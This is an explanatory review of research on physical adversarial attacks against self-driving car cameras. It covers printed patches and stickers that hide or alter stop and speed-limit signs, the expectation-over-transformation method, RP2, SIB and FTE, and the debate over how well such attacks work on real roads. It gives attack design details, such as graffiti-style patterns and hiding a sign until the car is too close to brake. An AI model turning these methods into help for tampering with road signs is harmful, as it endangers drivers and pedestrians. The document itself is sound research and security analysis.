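# Printed patches and sound attacks on the cameras of self-driving cars

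## How a self-driving car sees signs and obstacles

Adversarial attacks on car cameras are deliberate changes to a road scene, or to the way a camera records it, that cause a car's software to misread the image. The best-known kind uses an adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed with the help of a neural network to make such a network misread what the camera sees. The software may then fail to detect a stop sign that carries a patch. A second kind uses sound, which can disturb the motion sensors that stabilize some cameras and blur the picture. Researchers in security and computer vision have published attacks on driving software since 2017. Misread images affect road safety when they lead to a wrong driving decision, such as running a stop sign, but many do not.

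Many cars already act on camera images. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had brought its driverless service to 14 cities by early September 2026 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). From 14 October, anyone with its app could hail a ride in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Ordinary cars have cameras too. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found that at least 13 offer traffic sign recognition, which finds and reads road signs in camera images.

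### From light to brakes

This section follows a stop sign through the software of a car driving towards it at 25 miles per hour on a city street. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on the security of driving AI, presents a test version of the usual software chain and describes every stage, and this section uses the same stages.

Light from the sign passes through the lens and falls on the image sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells. The camera turns the sensor's readings into a frame, a table of red, green and blue values for each pixel. Twenty frames a second go to the object detector, a neural network that draws boxes around objects in an image, names them and gives each a confidence score. The software discards any box whose score falls below a threshold, which Shen and colleagues set at 0.3 or 0.4 depending on the detector. The car can therefore miss a sign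 even when the detector has drawn a low-scoring box around it. Telling similar signs apart, such as different speed limits, often takes two steps. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) describes them as detection, which locates the sign, and classification, which identifies its type.

Distance strongly affects whether a detector finds a sign, even without an attack. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed a roadside stop sign from 45 metres down to 4 and ran the video through several detectors. YOLO v2, an older model, found the unaltered sign in every frame within 10 metres, in 71.3% of frames between 10 and 15 metres, in 31.3% between 15 and 20, and in none beyond that. Its successor, YOLO v3, found the sign in every frame within 20 metres and in 80.1% of frames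 between 20 and 25.

Since a single frame is weak evidence, the boxes go to a tracker, software that links detections across frames and keeps following an object through short gaps. In the chain that Shen and colleagues built, the tracker starts a track for a stop sign after four frames of detection and drops it only after 40 missed frames in a row, or two seconds. The tracker also needs to know how far away the sign is. One method looks up the car's GPS position on a detailed map and uses the distance to the next intersection. Another relies on the standard sizes of stop signs, so a sign that looks half as tall is twice as far away.

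Some cars then combine the camera's detections with data from lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), radar or a map, a step called fusion. The extra sensors can catch the camera's mistakes about obstacles, because a laser can measure the shape of a stopped truck whatever is painted on it. However, Shen and colleagues cite two studies in which specially shaped objects defeated a combination of sensors. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that only the camera can read a sign, so lidar cannot correct a misreading. A map can fill this gap if it lists the sign and is up to date.

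The planner is the software that sets the car's path and speed, including when to stop. It calculates the distance the car needs to brake comfortably to a stop. Shen and colleagues take comfortable braking to be 3.4 metres per second squared, which gives about 18 metres from 25 miles per hour. Once a tracked stop sign is within that distance, the planner begins to slow the car. If the track disappears during braking, the planner returns the car to its normal speed. A controller converts the planner's output into throttle and brake commands a hundred times a second. As the car slows, the next frame shows the sign from a slightly different position than if the car had kept its speed. Engineers call a test that includes this feedback a closed loop.

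Some cars replace these stages with an end-to-end driving model, a neural network that turns sensor data directly into a path or controls without first making a separate list of signs.

### Driver assistance and driverless operation

The consequences of a missed stop sign depend on who is supposed to be watching the road. The industry uses a scale from SAE International, an engineering society, that sorts cars into levels from 0 to 5. At level 2, the highest level common in private cars when Shen and colleagues wrote, the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must monitor the road and be ready to take over. Level 3 systems let the driver look away under set conditions, but must alert the driver when they need to take over. Level 4 cars, which include robotaxis, need no driver within a limited area or set of conditions, and level 5 cars would have no such limits.

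In a car with driver assistance, a person remains responsible for stopping, so a sign hidden from the camera does harm only if that person also misses it or has come to rely on the dashboard. A driverless car has no such person on board, though it usually has more sensors and a detailed map. A remote operator can step in after the car has brought itself to a safe state, but that is too late to make it stop at the line. A result from one type of car is therefore weak evidence about the other.

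### Why a pattern that people ignore can mislead a network

A driver can use general understanding to recognize a stop sign with a strange sticker on it, but the network has no such understanding. It multiplies pixel values by weights, adds up the results over many layers and outputs scores. Training sets the weights so that the scores are correct on the training images, but ordinary training doesn't require the network to use the same clues as a person.

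Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that barely perceptible changes to an image made a network misclassify it. The same changes often misled a second network trained on different images. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used simple arithmetic to explain why tiny changes to an image can change a classifier's answer. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x. Adding a small change η to the input shifts the score by w·η. If every element of η has the same tiny size ε and the same sign as its weight, the shifts add up to ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With 100,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and a change of 0.004 per input, the score moves by 4. Random changes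 of the same size would mostly cancel, which is why dirt on a sign is a much milder problem than a computed pattern. Real networks are not plain weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them. They found that changing each pixel by about the smallest step in an 8-bit image was enough to alter a large image classifier's answer.

That explains how small changes add up, but it is less clear on why two separately trained networks should be fooled by the same change. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images contain patterns that predict the right label but are fragile and mean nothing to people. To test this, they altered training pictures slightly so that a standard network put each one in a wrong class, then relabelled each picture with that class. The pictures looked mislabelled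 to a person, but a new network trained on them did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures, so the invisible patterns must have carried usable information. Two networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same patterns, and an attack that manipulates those patterns will work on both.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial examples could have causes other than the one they proposed. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) follows up on this by separating examples that exploit real patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights. If the distinction holds, there is no obvious reason why an attack that relies on a bug in one network should work on a car that runs a different one.

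*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for why networks can be fooled, based on how they store what they have learned. A network often represents more concepts than it has dimensions. One common image classifier, for example, distinguishes 1,000 classes using 512 numbers. The concepts have to overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. This interference stays small on natural images because few concepts are active at once, but an attacker can create combinations that never occur in nature. In small artificial networks, the attacks found by a standard search method closely matched the theoretical optimum (a cosine similarity of 0.92 or more, where 1 is a perfect match). The success rate of attacks transferred to a second network rose from 5% to 98% as the two networks' internal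 arrangements became more similar. Stevinson and colleagues describe overlap as a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability, and their tests on realistic networks used small pictures, not road scenes.

Most of this theory concerns faint changes spread over a whole image, whereas a patch is plainly visible but covers only one area. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a table with a banana on it, and a classifier labelled the photograph a banana with 97% confidence. When they put a small printed sticker next to the banana, the classifier labelled the new photograph a toaster with 99% confidence. In their explanation, a classifier must give one label to a picture that may contain several objects, so it learns to pick the most conspicuous one, and the sticker was more conspicuous to the network than any real object. An object detector labels each object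 separately, and they expected it to find a toaster where the sticker was and still label the rest of the scene correctly. Hiding a stop sign from a detector is therefore a different problem from making a classifier report a toaster.

### Routes and terms

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, divide physical attacks into those that alter the object and those that interfere with the camera. The first kind usually relies on a printed pattern, which has to keep working as distance, angle and light change. This is a large part of why results on a road differ from results on a screen. Sound attacks are of the second kind. They act on the inertial sensor, a small chip that measures acceleration or rotation and guides the image stabilizer in some cameras. Far fewer studies have examined sound attacks, though work on them continues, as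 in *Giving AI a Headache* (2026), on acoustic attacks against computer vision. Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *TPatch*, combined the two kinds in a printed patch that stays harmless until sound distorts the image. Attackers can also project light into the lens, as in *GhostImage* (2020), or aim lasers at the sensor.

Whatever the method, these attacks affect the software in one of three ways. In a hiding attack, the software misses a sign or obstacle that is there, so the car may drive on through a junction. An appearing attack, which some papers call a creating attack, makes the software detect something that is not there. For example, it may detect a poster beside an open road as a stop sign, causing the car to brake. An altering attack makes the software mistake one thing for another. Pavlitska and colleagues show software reading a 100 km/h sign as 40 km/h.

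Studies also differ in what they assume the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the target network, which is realistic for openpilot, a driver-assistance system with public code. A black-box attacker doesn't know how the network works, which is the normal situation with a car from a dealer because manufacturers keep their software closed. Black-box studies of such cars mostly depend on transfer, which means that a pattern made to fool one network also fools another. Researchers compute a pattern on a public detector and then drive a real car past it. Two thirds of the attacks that Shen and colleagues surveyed were white-box and only 9.3% were black-box, so most of the early literature assumes the best case for the attacker.

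Researchers can test an attack at the model level or the system level. A model-level result describes only the network's output, such as the share of frames in which the detector misses a stop sign. A system-level result describes what the whole car does, such as whether it crosses the stop line. The violation rate is the share of test runs in which the car breaks the rule. Shen and colleagues found that only 7.4% of papers on camera object detection had tested at the system level.

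A printed pattern can often fool the detector without changing how the car drives. In the 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, one pattern had an attack success rate of 71.2% against YOLO v2, averaged over all distances. Yet in ten simulated drives at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, the car never crossed the stop line. Part of the gap arises because the 71.2% includes frames taken at distances where YOLO v2 cannot detect an ordinary stop sign either. Scored the same way from the published detection rates, a sign with no pattern on it would have an "attack success rate" of about 66%.

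## The first printed stickers and the dispute over moving cameras, 2017 to 2018

Researchers disagreed from the beginning about whether a printed pattern could affect a moving car. By 2017 they knew that an altered picture could still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed with a phone. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), four computer scientists at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, doubted that this mattered on a road. Their paper, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, pointed out that a car films a stop sign from a changing distance and angle as it drives up. If a pattern works only within a narrow range of distances, the car will misread the sign briefly and read it correctly the rest of the way. A simple majority vote over recent frames would correct the error.

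### The case for not worrying

To test the idea, Lu and colleagues took 100 photographs of stop signs from a car window and cropped each one to the sign. They altered the crops with three standard methods to try to hide the signs from the YOLO detector. Then they printed the plain and altered signs on office paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which for such small prints corresponds to a real sign a few metres away. At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 65% of the plain signs but only 29% of those altered by the most effective method. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the plain signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the alteration made almost no difference.

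These figures are weaker evidence than they look because YOLO missed 72% of the plain signs at 1.5 metres, which left few detections for a pattern to prevent. Greater distance also didn't always make altered signs easier to recognise. In a parallel test with patterns made against a sign classifier, recognition of the signs altered by one method fell from 47% at 0.5 metres to 7% at 1.5, while recognition of plain prints fell from 67% to 30%. Lu and colleagues thought that these patterns were coarser and therefore easier to make out from further away.

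They also fixed poster-sized prints to a real stop sign and drove a Lincoln MKZ towards it several times, with a camera on the windscreen and YOLO running in the car. In one run YOLO mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognized it in all the others. Otherwise it recognized the altered prints about as well as the plain ones.

Lu and colleagues acknowledged that their attack on the detector was not ideal, because it lowered every number that YOLO outputs instead of concentrating on the stop-sign score. A more basic limit was that all three methods compute a pattern for one fixed view. The experiment showed that such patterns fail in other views, but not that every possible pattern would. Lu and colleagues left that question open, writing that adversarial examples might be "reduced to a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could build a pattern that worked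 under most viewing conditions. According to *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), some researchers went further and concluded that physical attacks were not feasible.

### Averaging over many views

About a week later, on 17 July 2017, Athalye replied in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post on the website of the AI company OpenAI. He agreed that ordinary patterns were fragile. He had altered a picture of a cat so that a classifier labelled it a desktop computer, and enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the right label. But he also presented another picture that the classifier misread at every zoom level he had designed the picture for.

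Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, set out the method, which they called expectation over transformation. Rather than looking for a picture that fools the network as it stands, the attacker looks for one that fools it on average over many simulated views. In symbols, the attacker searches for the altered picture x̂ that maximizes

E[ log P(ŷ | t(x̂)) ], with t drawn at random from T, and |x̂ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

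Here x is the original picture and ŷ is the wrong label that the attacker wants. One change of view, such as a zoom, rotation or shift in brightness, is written t, and t(x̂) is the altered picture after that change. T is the range of views the attacker prepares for, together with how likely each one is. P(ŷ | t(x̂)) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label in that view, and E is the average over all the views in T. The last condition limits the change to any pixel to ε, so that the picture still looks normal to a person. An ordinary attack is the case where T contains only the unchanged view.

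Because the method averages logarithms, a single very low probability lowers the score sharply. Suppose one pattern gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 from nine distances and 0.001 from a tenth. The average of its logarithms is about −0.70. A pattern that reaches only 0.6 from all ten distances scores about −0.51, so it ranks higher even though its average probability is lower. This suits an attacker because the target car will pass through every distance as it approaches the sign. A computer can't check every view, so at each step it draws a random sample and adjusts the pixels in the direction that helps most on average.

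Athalye and Sutskever compared expectation over transformation with simpler approaches by trying to make a classifier label a picture of a tabby cat an oil filter at any zoom from 1 to 5 times. An ordinary pattern worked only at the original size. A pattern computed for the five whole-number zooms worked at those zooms but failed between them. The pattern from expectation over transformation worked across the whole range. A later version of the paper, which Athalye wrote with three other co-authors, extended the method to solid objects. The classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different sides and in different light, and a 3D-printed baseball an espresso in 59 of 100.

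According to the later version, the method gives no guarantee for views outside T, and the attacker generally has to change the picture more as the range of views widens. The method still answered the question that Lu and colleagues had left open, at least for classifiers, but nobody had yet tried it on a road sign in traffic.

In December 2017 Brown and colleagues, whose sticker made a classifier report a toaster, extended the same average to random background scenes and positions in the picture. They also dropped the limit ε and allowed any pattern that stayed within one area. An attacker therefore didn't need to know the scene, lighting or camera angle in advance. A patch computed on four classifiers also worked on a fifth, but it had to be much larger than a pattern made for one known picture and one known network. Against a commercial phone app, it had some effect only when it filled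 a large part of the image.

### Stickers on a stop sign

The experiment that brought road signs into the argument had first appeared in July 2017, the same month as the Illinois paper. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It also averages over views, but many of them are real photographs of a sign from different distances and angles and in different light, because the team suspected that simulation alone would miss some physical effects. RP2 keeps the pattern on the sign, since an attacker can't control the background, and favours colours that a printer can reproduce. The team made some patterns look like graffiti so that passers-by would ignore them.

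Eykholt and colleagues trained the two sign classifiers they attacked and had full access to both. One learned 17 common American signs and classified 91% of its test images correctly. The other learned German signs, with American stop signs swapped in for the German ones, and reached 95.7%. In the laboratory test, the team photographed each sign from 15 fixed positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. A photograph counted as a success only if the classifier gave the wrong label the team had chosen and had classified the unaltered sign correctly from the same position. For the drive-by test, they filmed with a phone from a car, starting about 250 feet from the sign and driving towards it at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame.

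| Sign and alteration | Classifier | Label the team wanted | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, full-size poster | American | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stop, graffiti-style stickers | American | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | not reported |
| Stop, black and white stickers | American | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Right Turn, poster with altered arrow | American | Stop | 73.3% | not reported |
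| Stop, black and white stickers | German | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

The American classifier read the plain stop sign correctly in every frame of the drive-by test, so its errors there came from the patterns. However, fifteen positions is a small sample, and each one accounts for almost seven percentage points. The graffiti-style stickers failed in five positions, all within 10 feet of the sign, and in four of those the classifier still gave "Stop" as its first answer.

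Eykholt and colleagues also reported a weakness that became central to the dispute. A person had cropped every image to the sign before the classifier received it. When the team cropped at random instead, keeping most of the sign in the picture, the black and white stickers produced the chosen label in 70% of cases on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. They produced a wrong label of any kind in 90% of cases on the American classifier and 100% on the German one. The rates for any wrong label are more relevant to safety, because a car that reads a stop sign as anything else may not stop.

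### Cropped signs and whole scenes

The Illinois group replied in October with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). They ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the published images and videos of the RP2 signs, and then on full-resolution videos from the RP2 team. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

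Lu and colleagues attributed the difference to the way detectors work. When a person crops an image neatly to the sign and resizes it, this removes most of the variation in distance and angle that a pattern has to survive. A detector has to find the sign itself, and its boxes rarely fit well, so the pattern lands in a different place within the box each time. The RP2 classifiers also worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, where a pattern needs to change less to have an effect. YOLO also uses some of the sign's surroundings to decide what the sign is.

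This was a strong objection to calling the RP2 result an attack on cars, but it tested only whether the stickers transferred to other networks. The RP2 team had computed them for two sign classifiers, and the Illinois group tried them on detectors with different designs and training. A pattern that fails to transfer may only need to be computed again for the new network. Lu and colleagues also wrote that no application needs to classify closely cropped signs, yet traffic sign recognition often does so in its second step. Those crops come from a detector, so the random-crop figures are a better guide to that case than the headline figures. The group did not claim that detectors were immune, only that nobody had shown they were vulnerable.

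Two months later, three of the four authors showed otherwise in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They computed patterns from videos of a camera approaching stop signs and inserted them digitally into footage. Faster R-CNN found the sign in all 260 frames without the pattern but in only 12 with it. Printed versions were much less effective. Of three designs stuck to a real sign and filmed from a car, only the most heavily altered was clearly harder to detect than a plain sign nearby. Faster R-CNN found it in 37% of frames and the plain sign in 74%. The altered sign worked best in front of a tree, where the authors suspected that poor contrast helped to hide it. Close up and against the sky, the detector found it in 48 of 51 frames. Patterns limited to a small part of the sign worked only occasionally.

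The RP2 team was working on the same problem. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, described a video in which YOLO detected a stickered stop sign only when the camera was close to it, which they thought would probably be too late for a car to brake safely. In the full study, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), they explained that their first patterns had stopped working as soon as the sign moved to another part of the image. They added random positions and rotations to the simulated views and designed the new patterns to lower the highest stop-sign score in any of the detector's boxes, instead of changing a single label. They computed the patterns for YOLO v2, then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to measure how well the attack transferred. The table gives the share of frames in which each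 detector missed the sign.

| Alteration | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Two stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

Eykholt and colleagues gave no matching figures for an unaltered sign. This matters little for YOLO v2, since Wang and colleagues later found that it detected a plain stop sign in every frame within 10 metres. The transfer figures are harder to interpret because the team's version of Faster R-CNN reports an object only when it is at least 80% confident. A sign it recognized with 75% confidence would count as missed. The recordings also started only 30 feet (about nine metres) from the sign. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour needs about 18 metres to stop comfortably, so it would have to start braking before the first frame.

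Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) tested a longer approach in *ShapeShifter*. They applied expectation over transformation to Faster R-CNN, printed three altered stop signs and set each beside a real one in a parking lot. Then they filmed from a car that started about 200 feet away and drove at 5 to 15 miles per hour. The detector found the real sign in every frame. It recognized an altered sign as a stop sign in only one frame across the three videos, which had 405, 445 and 367 frames. It took the first sign for a person in 190 frames and found nothing there in 214. A driverless car that detects a person at the roadside may well slow down anyway. The design that aimed only to make the detector miss or misname the sign barely transferred to other detectors. Of the seven that Chen and colleagues tried, six still found a stop sign in all 15 indoor test photographs, and the seventh found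 one in 12.

### What the experiments settled

By the summer of 2018 it was clear that changes in distance and angle do not by themselves protect a detector. The Illinois group had still been right about several other things. Attacking a classifier that receives a neatly cropped image is a much weaker test than attacking a detector that searches a whole scene. The original RP2 signs did not fool YOLO, and the RP2 team had to compute new ones for it. The patterns that worked on detectors were large and easy to see, and they transferred unevenly to other detectors.

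None of these experiments tested what a car would do. Eykholt, Chen and their colleagues ran their networks on recordings from cars that people were driving, so a missed sign could not change the car's speed or what the camera filmed next. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that nobody knew whether the attack would work against a full control system.

The majority vote was also only a guess at how a car combines frames. The tracker in Shen and colleagues' software chain drops a stop sign only after 40 misses in a row. The two stickers hid the sign from YOLO v2 in 63.5% of outdoor frames, which is enough to win a majority vote. But if the remaining frames, in which YOLO v2 detected the sign, were spread along the approach, such a tracker could keep tracking the sign and the car would stop. If those frames all came in the last few feet, as in the 2017 video, the car would register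 the sign too late. The overall percentage is the same in both cases, and researchers could distinguish them only later, by re-testing RP2 in driving simulators and on real cars.

Reviewers have generally taken this early work seriously. In *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Akhtar and Mian take the RP2 signs as proof of a real-world threat. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) credits expectation over transformation with opening a new line of research on physical attacks, and notes that others extended the method to fool Faster R-CNN. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) calls the toaster patch primitive but treats it as the foundation for later patches.

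*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes adversarial examples as imperceptible to human eyes and as a "huge risk" to AI in automated driving. The first description fits altered image files better than printed signs. Chen and colleagues wrote that a person would probably notice the changes to their signs. They also printed fainter versions, but these did much worse in the indoor tests, so they left them out of the drive-by test.

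## Hiding signs, people and cars from object detectors, from 2018

By the summer of 2018 two teams had hidden stop signs from object detectors, but only under narrow conditions. Eykholt and colleagues started filming about nine metres from the sign, and Chen and colleagues altered almost the whole face of the sign. Later researchers aimed for longer distances and smaller patterns, and extended the attacks to pedestrians and vehicles. Many reported high success rates. Since 2023 other researchers have tested such attacks on thousands of real photographs, or with stricter rules for what counts as success, and have often found lower rates.

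### Thousands of guesses in every frame

To fool a classifier, an attacker has to change only one answer, but a detector makes thousands of predictions for each image. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works in YOLO v5, a widely used detector. YOLO v5 lays three grids over an image of 640 by 640 pixels, with 20, 40 and 80 cells along each side, and tries three box shapes in every cell. That makes 3 × (400 + 1,600 + 6,400) = 25,200 candidate boxes. For each box, the network outputs a probability that it contains an object, a score for every class of object and a correction to the box's position. The coarse grid suits large objects and the fine grid small ones, so different boxes matter as the car gets closer to a sign.

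Most boxes contain only road or sky and score below the detector's threshold, but several usually cover the same sign. The detector removes these duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box and dropping the others that overlap it. If a pattern lowers the score of the best box, the next best takes its place, so a hiding attack has to push every box on the sign below the threshold in the same frame.

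Suppose that thirty boxes cover a sign and a pattern defeats each of them in 99% of frames. If the boxes failed independently, all thirty would fail together in only 74% of frames (0.99³⁰). The actual figure is higher because neighbouring boxes share most of the network's calculations and tend to fail together. An appearing attack needs only one box to score above the threshold, but the pattern has to supply all the evidence for a sign that isn't there.

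Detectors also use an object's surroundings. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) measured this effect by filming a stop sign with and without its pole. Outdoors, their stickers fooled the detector YOLO v3 in 76.6% of frames without the pole and 53% with it. Indoors, the figures were 100% and 92.4%.

### Stop signs and speed limits at up to 30 metres

Zhao and colleagues bought a real stop sign, put printed stickers on it and filmed it with two phones. Their attack, which later papers call SIB, was white-box and targeted YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN. They filmed from 5 to 25 metres away, at angles from head-on to 60 degrees, in sunny and cloudy weather, and ran the detectors on the recordings afterwards. For the appearing attack, they filmed a 60-centimetre-square poster designed to be detected as a stop sign.

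Against YOLO v3, the hiding stickers worked better from far away. Averaged over the angles, they succeeded in 89% of frames between 20 and 25 metres and in 70% between 10 and 15. The stickers may not fully explain the higher figure, since Zhao and colleagues counted every frame and YOLO v3 can also miss a sign without stickers at that distance. The poster worked better close up. On a cloudy day it succeeded in over 98% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and the rate generally fell with distance.

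Zhao and colleagues argued that an attack only needs to hide a sign until the car is 10 metres away, because the car may then be unable to stop in time. At 25 miles per hour, stopping within 10 metres takes a deceleration of about 6.2 metres per second squared, nearly twice the comfortable rate that Shen and colleagues assumed. A car can brake that hard on a dry road, but it would have almost no time to react.

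They also reported results for the 100 consecutive frames, about 3.3 seconds of video, in which the attack worked best. This helps to show whether the misses were close together, which matters for a tracker. Outdoors, all but one of their sticker designs fooled YOLO v3 in more than half of all frames, and in at least 93% of frames during the best stretch beyond 10 metres.

For the road tests, a passenger filmed the sign from a moving car that started 25 metres away. The car drove straight past the sign on one route and turned left at a crossroad on the other. Jia and colleagues ran a similar test with a 40 km/h speed limit sign. The table shows the share of frames in which each attack succeeded.

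| Road test | Hiding | Appearing |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, straight road, 6 km/h | 75% | 63% |
| Zhao and colleagues, straight road, 30 km/h | 72% | 76% |
| Zhao and colleagues, crossroad, 6 km/h | 64% | 81% |
| Zhao and colleagues, crossroad, 30 km/h | 60% | 78% |
| Jia and colleagues, 20 to 30 km/h | 96.5% | 60.5% |

In their conclusion, Zhao and colleagues report a success rate of over 72% at 30 km/h, but that figure leaves out the 60% success rate for the hiding attack at the crossroad.

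Jia and colleagues, whose attack later papers call FTE, trained YOLO v5 on photographs of Chinese road signs and then attacked it. They recorded more than 1,000 video clips at distances of up to 30 metres, in sun, under cloud and at night. Besides hiding and appearing attacks, they tried two altering attacks. In the road test, the detector misread the 40 sign in 90.5% of frames, and in a separate trial it read the sign as 60, the number the team had chosen, in 92.9%. The team counted a sign as hidden only if the detector had scored the unaltered sign above its threshold, so missed plain signs can't explain the high figure for hiding.

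Success rates varied more across the wider set of recordings. The hiding attack worked in only half of the frames at some distances and angles under cloud, and in fewer than 70% at some distances at night, which the team attributed to reflections. The appearing attack almost failed beyond 25 metres during the day.

Both teams tested transfer by running their recordings through other detectors. The FTE hiding pattern, made on YOLO v5, succeeded in 95% of frames on Faster R-CNN, 95% on SSD, 71% on RetinaNet and 98% on CenterNet. The pattern that turned 40 into 60 succeeded in 59%, 46%, 2% and 0% on the same four. This difference makes sense because hiding a sign only requires destroying the evidence for it, while a chosen misreading requires adding evidence that also works on another network. Jia and colleagues had also trained all five detectors on the same photographs, which makes transfer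 easier than it would be against a car whose manufacturer uses its own images.

SIB's hiding patterns succeeded on other detectors in 58% to 78% of outdoor frames when they were made on Faster R-CNN, but mostly in fewer than 20% when they were made on YOLO v3.

### The same kind of attack on 14,651 real signs

The SIB and FTE tests produced a lot of video but covered very few signs. Other researchers tested more widely by pasting patterns digitally onto pictures, usually without matching the scene's light or angle. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues built a benchmark, *REAP* (2023), to combine scale with realism. It contains 14,651 real road signs in 8,433 street photographs from around the world. The team estimated the viewing angle and lighting of each sign so that software can draw a patch on it roughly as a camera would have recorded it. To check this method, they photographed 44 pairs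 of real signs with and without a printed patch and compared the photographs with the drawn versions. The rest of the work was digital and used still pictures.

They ran white-box attacks on three detectors, using one pattern for each type of sign. The patterns came from two established methods, RP2 and DPatch, which did about equally well. The table gives the share of signs that each detector missed or misclassified.

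| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| Small (25 cm square) | 15.4% | 33.7% | 32.0% |
| Medium (twice the area) | 22.4% | 42.7% | 35.4% |
| Large (four times the area) | 50.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% |

A small patch added only 11 to 18 percentage points to the detectors' normal error rate. Hingun and colleagues concluded that patch attacks "may present a smaller threat than previously believed".

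They attributed part of the earlier optimism about these attacks to how researchers had tested them. On a simplified version of the benchmark, with signs grouped by shape and size, they compared real signs with drawn signs pasted onto random backgrounds. The small patch had an attack success rate of 73.1% on the drawn signs and 39.2% on the real ones against Faster R-CNN, and 88.6% and 38.9% against YOLOF. Results on the drawn signs were also a poor guide to which types of sign were easiest to attack. Lighting explained much of the gap. When the team left out the lighting adjustment, the success rate rose by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN.

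This is strong evidence against success rates from pasted patches, but weaker evidence against SIB or the RP2 road tests. The large patch had a success rate of 82% to 86% on the simplified benchmark. Hingun and colleagues note that this patch is close to the size the earlier teams used, so their results agree with the earlier ones at that size. They argue that such a large patch matters less in practice because it would draw attention. That is reasonable for a patch that has to stay up for weeks, but a driverless car could pass the sign before anyone reports it.

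The benchmark favours the attacker by assuming full knowledge of the network, but it leaves out the later SIB and FTE methods, so it could overstate or understate the threat. It also uses still pictures, which can't show how detections build up as a car approaches. Training on patched signs made the detectors much harder to fool. With the large patch, the share of signs that Faster R-CNN missed fell from 50.0% to 13.9%.

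### People and vehicles

Patterns are harder to use on pedestrians than on flat signs because clothes crease as people move. An earlier team had hidden people from a detector by having them hold a printed patch on cardboard. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, found that such a patch printed on a T-shirt fooled YOLO v2 in only 18% of frames. They then designed a pattern that allowed for creases and filmed people walking indoors and outdoors in a shirt printed with it. The new shirt fooled YOLO v2 in 57% of frames and Faster R-CNN in 47%. In digital tests, with the pattern inserted into existing video, the rates were 74% and 61%.

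Xu and colleagues counted a frame as a success only if the detector missed the wearer and also found a person in ordinary clothes, so a detector that missed everybody did not count as fooled. The shirt worked well within about 4 metres of the camera and 20 degrees of head-on. Beyond 7 metres the camera couldn't record the pattern clearly. A car braking comfortably can stop within 7 metres only from about 15 miles per hour or less, so on a faster road the detector would probably have found the person well before the shirt could work. In the digital tests, a pattern made for one of the two detectors fooled the other in only 10% to 13% of frames. The team was mainly thinking of surveillance cameras, which often film people at close range.

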